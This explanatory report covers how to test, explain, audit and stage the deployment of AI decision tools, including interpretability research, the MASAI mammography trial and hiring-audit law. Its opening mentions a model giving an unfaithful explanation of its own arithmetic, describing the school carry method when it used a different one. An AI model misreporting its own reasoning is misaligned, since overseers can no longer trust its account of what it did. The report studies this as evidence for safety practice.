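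When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and then answered Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered Sacramento, which is strong evidence that it had used an intermediate step. In another case, tracing showed that the model added 36 and 59 by two parallel routes, one that estimated the total and one that worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, it gave a plausible but unfaithful explanation, describing the method taught in schools, in which one carries the 1.

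The method has also explained one reason a model might invent facts about a person. The model declined by default to answer questions about people, unless features for a familiar name suppressed that response. The researchers could make it invent facts about a made-up person by activating those features. The same error could arise without their intervention if a name is familiar but the model has learned little else about the person. An insurer might check for a similar fault on a rare type of claim whose name the tool recognises from a few documents.

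Tracing still leaves out a great deal. The team reported that tracing gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published were among the successes. Understanding even a prompt of a few dozen words took hours, and a landslip claim with a policy attached runs to thousands of words. In a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, the readable model matched the original's output only about half the time.

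Shortcuts for this work are not yet dependable. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) used SHAP to score 116 internal features, then altered each feature to measure its actual effect on the output. The correlation between a feature's score and the size of its effect was between 0.26 and 0.28, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The scores did not reliably indicate whether a feature pushed the output up or down.

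### Do explanations help people decide?

Useful explanations should help people accept more of an AI's right answers and reject more of its wrong ones. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues tested this with product reviews and questions from a law school entrance exam, using an AI about as accurate as the participants. People did better with the AI's help than without it, but adding explanations did not improve their results further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

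In a randomised experiment by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), 457 US clinicians diagnosed the cause of breathing failure from descriptions of real patients. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. Some then saw predictions from an AI that was deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing heart failure in patients with a high body mass index.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy |
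|---|---|
| Standard AI, no explanation | +2.9 points |
| Standard AI with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased AI, no explanation | −11.3 points |
| Biased AI with heat maps | −9.1 points |

The heat maps for the biased AI highlighted areas that had nothing to do with the diagnosis, so in principle they exposed the fault. Showing them recovered only about two of the eleven lost points, a difference that was not statistically significant. Automation bias seems to extend to explanations.

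*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which people had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations made people less likely to accept wrong answers in the largest mazes, but not in small ones. They helped in the largest mazes because they highlighted a path, and following a path is much easier than solving the maze. These mazes were hard for people, and the experiment doesn't show what happens on cases that are hard for the AI.

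Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations generally improve decisions only when they help a person verify the answer. The theory fits the other experiments well. A doctor can't tell from a heat map on an X-ray whether the diagnosis is right. A quotation from the policy helps an insurer's employee more, if they read the clause itself and not just the tool's summary. For a landslip claim, even the right clause may not settle the main question, such as whether the slope moved gradually.

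### Testing or explaining?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, argue that doctors should rely on thorough testing, including on patients from other hospitals, instead of explanations of individual decisions. A heat map may show that a model used part of a lung, but not whether it responded to signs of pneumonia there or to something irrelevant. Doctors tend to assume that it responded to whatever they would have looked for themselves. The method that produces the explanation can also fail, often at an unknown rate. Doctors already prescribe some drugs whose mechanisms nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they are safe and effective.

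The experiment with biased AI and the failures of heat maps support them. But testing counts a right answer as a success even if the reason behind it is wrong, and a wrong reason may cause failures when conditions change. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) give an example in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model produced readable rules, including one that asthma lowered the risk of death. The rule matched the records because hospitals had been sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved lives.

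A model that used this pattern to send patients with asthma home would have put them in danger. The project's most accurate model, a neural network, had learned from the same records and might well contain the same pattern, so the researchers decided not to use it on patients. More testing on past records would have counted its predictions for patients with asthma as correct. Records from other hospitals would not have helped if those hospitals also gave these patients extra care.

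In a later case, researchers used an explanation to predict a failure and then confirmed it. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined an image classifier that was good at recognising horses. Heat maps showed that it often relied on a photographer's tag in the corner, which appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures. The classifier no longer recognised the horse when the researchers removed the tag, and it labelled a picture of a car "horse" when they added one.

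Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanations can help developers find faults in a model, and object mainly to using them to justify a decision about one patient, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. The pneumonia rule came from a model that people could read directly, so the explanation was certainly faithful to the model. But heat maps and written reasoning must be checked, as the researchers checked the photographer's tag. Many of the explanations Huang and colleagues tested described errors that never recurred.

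For rare failures, even an uncertain explanation can save a lot of testing. Suppose the tool wrongly refuses half of all claims that mention a retaining wall built without planning permission, and 1 claim in 5,000 mentions one. The failure rate is 1 in 10,000, so a random test of 1,000 claims would probably include no such error. If an explanation of a single refusal cites the wall, the insurer can spend an afternoon testing 20 valid claims that mention such a wall, and expect about ten wrong refusals. If the tool decides all 20 correctly, the explanation was probably wrong.

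## When is the evidence enough to deploy?

The insurer will never have complete evidence about rare claims. It can reasonably deploy its tool anyway if the harm the tool might plausibly do before the next check is tolerable and staff would notice that harm in time to stop it. People who agree about the evidence can still disagree about how much harm is tolerable, because that is partly a question of values.

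### Writing an assurance case

An assurance case sets out a claim, the argument for it, the evidence and the known doubts. Suppose the insurer adds the guard that sends a person every refusal of an insurance claim for an uninhabitable home. It tests the tool and guard together on 30,000 past insurance claims, and experts find no serious errors. The top claim of its assurance case might be that the tool can decide the next 100,000 insurance claims with no more than about ten serious errors. Five smaller claims support this top claim.

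| Supporting claim | Evidence | Known doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Serious errors are rarer than 1 in 10,000 | None in 30,000 random past claims | The experts may have missed some |
| 2. The next claims will resemble the tested ones | The mix of claims has been stable for three years | A wet winter would bring more landslips |
| 3. The tool will stay the same | The supplier must give 30 days' notice of a new model | The contract doesn't cover changes to safety filters |
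| 4. A person will see every refusal that could leave a family homeless | The guard caught all 500 test refusals | Some customers may not tick the "uninhabitable" box |
| 5. Staff will notice if errors increase | Monthly audits and a review of complaints | Some families never complain |

The first claim gives a failure rate, and the next two let the insurer apply that rate to new insurance claims. Multiplying 1 in 10,000 by 100,000 gives the ten errors in the top claim. The last two claims limit the harm if the first three are wrong. Confidence falls when an argument needs several claims to all be true. If the insurer is 95% sure of each of the first three, it may be only 85% sure of all three, because the 5% doubts can add up.

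Bloomfield and Rushby want critics to attack a case like this before anyone relies on it. The insurer can respond to a doubt by collecting more evidence, narrowing what it claims about the tool or openly accepting the risk. To address the wet winter, for example, it could keep landslip claims away from the tool until it has tested the tool on a wet winter's records.

### Releasing the tool in stages

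If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, a stage of 100,000 claims would produce ten serious errors on average, but about one time in 20 it would produce more than 15 by chance. Managers should decide before the stage begins whether they could accept that many wrong refusals. If they couldn't, they should choose a smaller stage, such as 10,000 claims, where the average would be one.

They also need a rule for when to stop. Suppose they will withdraw the tool at the fourth serious error. If the true rate of serious errors is 1 in 10,000, they have a 99% chance of stopping before the 100,000 claims are finished, on average after about 40,000. If the rate is 1 in 100,000, they have only a 2% chance of withdrawing a good tool by mistake. But the rule counts only errors that someone finds. If staff find half of them, the chance of stopping the tool with the 1 in 10,000 rate falls to 73%, and about eight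 serious errors will have occurred by the time staff find the fourth.

Errors also take time to surface. At the insurer's normal pace, 100,000 claims take about five weeks. If families take three months to complain, the stage will be over before the first complaint arrives. Giving the tool 10,000 claims a month would leave time to react.

A clean stage justifies a larger one only to the extent that people have checked its decisions. Checking all 100,000 would take one person about 20 years. If experts check a random 30,000 and find no serious errors, the insurer has 60,000 clean claims in total, and the next stage can include 200,000 claims with the same limit of ten errors.

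Airlines must also be ready to stop flying an aircraft. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a system in which airlines report all incidents promptly, investigators examine them, and the US regulator orders corrections or grounds a fleet, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. They cite a statistical model in which repairing faults as they appear makes a fleet much safer in the long run, even if some repairs are imperfect and the aircraft keep flying in the meantime.

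Withdrawing an AI tool is safe only if people can do its work. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a study of doctors who looked for growths in the bowel. Before AI became routine, they found growths in 28.4% of examinations done without it. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4%. The study compared two periods without randomisation, so the AI may not have caused the fall. Still, an insurer that might have to withdraw its tool should keep some claims handlers in practice at assessing claims without it.

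### The Swedish mammography trial

Bengio and colleagues recommend gradual release "as in clinical trials" for AI that could affect users' mental health. MASAI, the largest randomised trial of AI in breast screening, shows what such a trial can establish. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to have their mammograms read either with AI support or in the usual way, by two radiologists.

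The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists saw the score and made the final decision. Among roughly the first 40,000 women in the AI group, the AI failed to produce a score for 306, who had the usual reading instead.

In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report that the team planned a safety analysis after 80,000 women and could halt the trial if AI-supported reading found only 3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with the usual 5. It found 6.1, against 5.1 in the other group, so the trial continued. The check came so late that, if the rate had been 3, about 80 women in the AI group would already have left screening with a cancer that the usual method would have found. The team also monitored how often radiologists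 called women back for more tests, which could have given an earlier warning.

The main outcome, interval cancer, took longer to measure. An interval cancer is one that a doctor diagnoses between screenings, either because the last screening missed it or because it was not yet visible then. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

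| | AI-supported reading | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but this amounts to about 82 cancers against 93. Two equally good methods would differ by at least that much by chance about 40% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% lower rate to an 18% higher one.

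The trial still met its aim, which was to show that AI-supported reading was not much worse. The team had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers, given the radiologists' time that AI would save. The upper limit of 18% is just inside that margin, but the same data would have failed with a margin of 10%. The choice of 20% was therefore a judgement about how much risk to accept for a 44% cut in reading, and could not be made on statistical grounds alone.

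Finding more cancers at screening is useful only if it helps patients. Over the whole trial, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and the usual reading found 5.0, according to Sánchez. AI-supported reading thus found about 75 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other extra cancers might have been found at the next screening, and others might never have caused harm. The gain in sensitivity was in invasive cancers, which makes harmless findings a less likely explanation, but the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

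The results are good evidence for using this AI version to reduce radiologists' work in a similar programme. They don't show that AI reduces interval cancers or that it could read mammograms alone. The trial used one reading centre, one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists. Other studies also found benefits, though smaller ones in the prospective trials. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes one trial in which replacing a radiologist with AI raised detection by 4% and another in which AI support raised it by 14%. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that, in routine use, detection rose from 5.7 to 6.7 per 1,000 in a German study of 463,094 women.

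Even a trial of this size provides little evidence about rare types of cancer, because the two groups had only about 175 interval cancers combined. The insurer would need about 1.8 million claims, nearly two years' worth, to compare errors that occur once in 10,000 claims with the same precision.

### Which changes call for new tests?

The trial used version 1.7 of the AI product Transpara. Version 2.1 became available to clinics in December 2024, more than a year before the main results appeared. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on 117,709 old Norwegian examinations. Among cancers that radiologists had found at screening, the share with the top score rose from 87.1% with version 1.7 to 93.5% with version 2.1. Among 200 interval cancers, the number with the top score barely changed, from 90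 to 89.

That total stayed stable even though many individual scores changed. The new version raised 23 interval cancers to the top score and moved 24 others out of it. Under the Swedish rules, those 24 women would no longer have had a second radiologist. An insurer that compared only the total errors of two versions could miss similar changes, so it should look at every claim on which the versions disagree.

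Lång and colleagues plan to keep the trial's mammograms so that researchers can test later versions on them. The insurer could keep a similar archive of graded claims, with extra rare claims and every serious error it has found. Pan and colleagues recommend retesting after every change, and they count each change that a self-updating system keeps as a new version. The insurer might retest as follows.

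| Change | What becomes doubtful | New test |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Almost all earlier results | Run the archive, then start again with a small stage |
| New prompt | Decisions the new words affect, and possibly others | Run the archive and grade a fresh random sample |
| New policy wording | Decisions that depend on the changed clauses | Have experts grade claims under those clauses |
| New guard or connected software | The errors it should prevent | Feed it known errors and broken inputs |
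| New kinds of customer | The overall failure rate | Grade fresh claims from the new group |
| New reviewers or a faster workflow | The share of errors that people catch | Plant known errors among real cases |

A sentence about landslips in the prompt might change how a language model reads a subsidence claim, so testing only landslip claims isn't enough. The archive will also become a less reliable test if engineers repeatedly adjust the tool to pass it.

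Regular audits can detect changes that nobody announces. Suppose experts audit 50 rare claims a month and raise an alarm if they find 16 or more errors. At the usual 20% error rate, they will raise a false alarm about once every 32 months. If the error rate rises to 30%, each audit has a 43% chance of detecting the rise, so detection will take a little over two months on average. By then the tool will have made about 190 extra errors. Larger audits would detect the rise sooner, and the insurer can compare their cost with the cost of those errors.

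The way people use an AI can also change. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists may come to rely on the AI too much once trials have shown it to be safe. Their checks on the AI could then become weaker, even though the trials' success depended on those checks.

### What access do outside auditors need?

The people who write an assurance case usually want to release the system, so an outside auditor can be a useful critic. To measure the insurer's error rate, the auditor needs to draw its own random sample from all the decisions and see the original documents. It can do this without looking inside the model, but it needs more access to judge how the system might behave in conditions the sample doesn't cover. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites research in which tests of outputs alone missed risks, but notes that deeper access can create security problems for developers.

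*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal, and it covers the companies that build the most capable models. It would let auditors examine model internals, training processes, the use of computing power and records of management decisions, and interview staff. To protect secrets, a few auditors could read sensitive material on the company's premises. The proposal has four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and the second relies less on what the company reports. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible.

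Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. They also want auditors to disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI, so they stand to benefit from more auditing, but the parallel with financial auditors is fair.

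Lawmakers have taken up independent auditing. In September 2026, California's governor signed laws that set up a framework for independent verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). A member of Congress had introduced a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July (*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, 2026). OpenAI, which would face independent audits itself, supports a measure that would require them, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026). People still disagree about how much of the results to publish. Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, writes that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

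An audit of the model's developer could show whether the developer tests new versions properly and announces them, which is relevant to the third claim in the insurer's case. It would not show how well the insurer's tool handles landslips.

### Did New York's mandatory audits work?

New York City has required audits of some hiring software since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses such software to choose or score candidates must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year and must publish a summary. The auditor compares how often the software selects people of each sex and ethnic group. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 40% ÷ 50% = 0.8. US agencies often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum ratio.

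For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours searching for audit results and found 116 audits. The city keeps no central collection, and some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. The 116 audits covered about 2% of the 500 largest US companies, although an industry report found that over 98% of those companies use software to track job applicants. The low number does not prove that employers broke the law, because they have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their software. *Null Compliance* (2024) named this problem "null compliance".

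Missing data can also change the result. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.84. If the tool also rejected 60 applicants who did not state their sex, and all of them were women, the ratio would be 0.53. Gerchick and colleagues found that allowing for missing data could bring many tools with acceptable published ratios below 0.8. They also describe an earlier set of 13 audit reports in which a fifth of the ratios lacked information, mostly for Indigenous groups. The audits were least informative about some of the smallest groups, just as a random sample of claims is least informative about rare events such as landslips.

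Enforcement was also weak. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the auditors made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the department. The department has since agreed to most of the auditors' recommendations.

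New York's law reflects poorly on mandatory audits, but many of its faults have known fixes. A public register would make audits easier to find, and clear rules on coverage would make it harder for employers to exempt themselves. The law is weaker evidence about audits with deep access to a developer, which would cost more and require scarcer skills.

### Which standard should the system meet?

One answer is that a system should do better than the people it would replace. Gommers and colleagues compared AI-supported reading with ordinary screening, and Waymo compares its cars with human drivers. The best argument for this standard is that delay also does harm. If the insurer's staff wrongly refuse 300 families a year and the tool would wrongly refuse 100, each year of delay means 200 more families are wrongly refused.

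But an average improvement can shift harm onto different people, and the public may not accept it. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who thought that even a tenfold reduction in Germany's 3,200 annual road deaths would not be nearly enough for driverless cars. They find it plausible that the target should be 100 or even 1,000 times better than human drivers.

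Aviation regulators instead set a fixed maximum of about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The aim is to make such a failure so unlikely that nobody expects one in the whole life of an aircraft type, which may make up to a billion flights. A fixed limit protects passengers however badly the alternative performs, and a company cannot meet it by choosing a weak comparison. But it can also block an improvement. With a limit of 50 serious errors a year, the insurer would have to reject the tool that makes 100 and keep the staff who make 300.

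The British principle of keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable" is a partial compromise. It still sets a limit on risk that nobody may exceed, but an organisation below that limit must keep reducing risk where the cost is reasonable. Bloomfield and Rushby use this principle to defend the higher risk that early users face in a staged release.

The strictest view is that nobody should deploy a system whose failure could be catastrophic and whose failure rate nobody can measure. *Position* (2026) supports the point about measurement, arguing that behavioural tests cannot verify the safety claims that AI governance now demands. Much of the argument about catastrophe comes from Bloomfield and Rushby, who accept learning from failures when some failures are tolerable, but not as the main safeguard when the harm is irreversible or threatens humanity's existence. A rule that stops the system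 at the fourth serious error does not help if the first causes irreparable harm. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that existential risks might require a failure rate of one in a trillion, which no feasible number of tests could establish. Liability insurers that exclude AI are similarly unwilling to accept a risk they cannot measure, though the losses they fear are financial.

It is hard to decide when this position applies, because someone can imagine a catastrophe for almost any system, and keeping the old system may carry unmeasured risks too. The position is most persuasive when a credible chain of events leads to irreversible harm and no independent safeguard can interrupt it.

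The insurer can use different standards for different decisions. It could let the tool settle windscreen claims if the tool is more accurate than staff, set a fixed annual limit on serious errors, and require a person's approval before the tool refuses a claim for an uninhabitable home. The reviewers will make mistakes too, so the insurer has to measure their error rate as well as the tool's.
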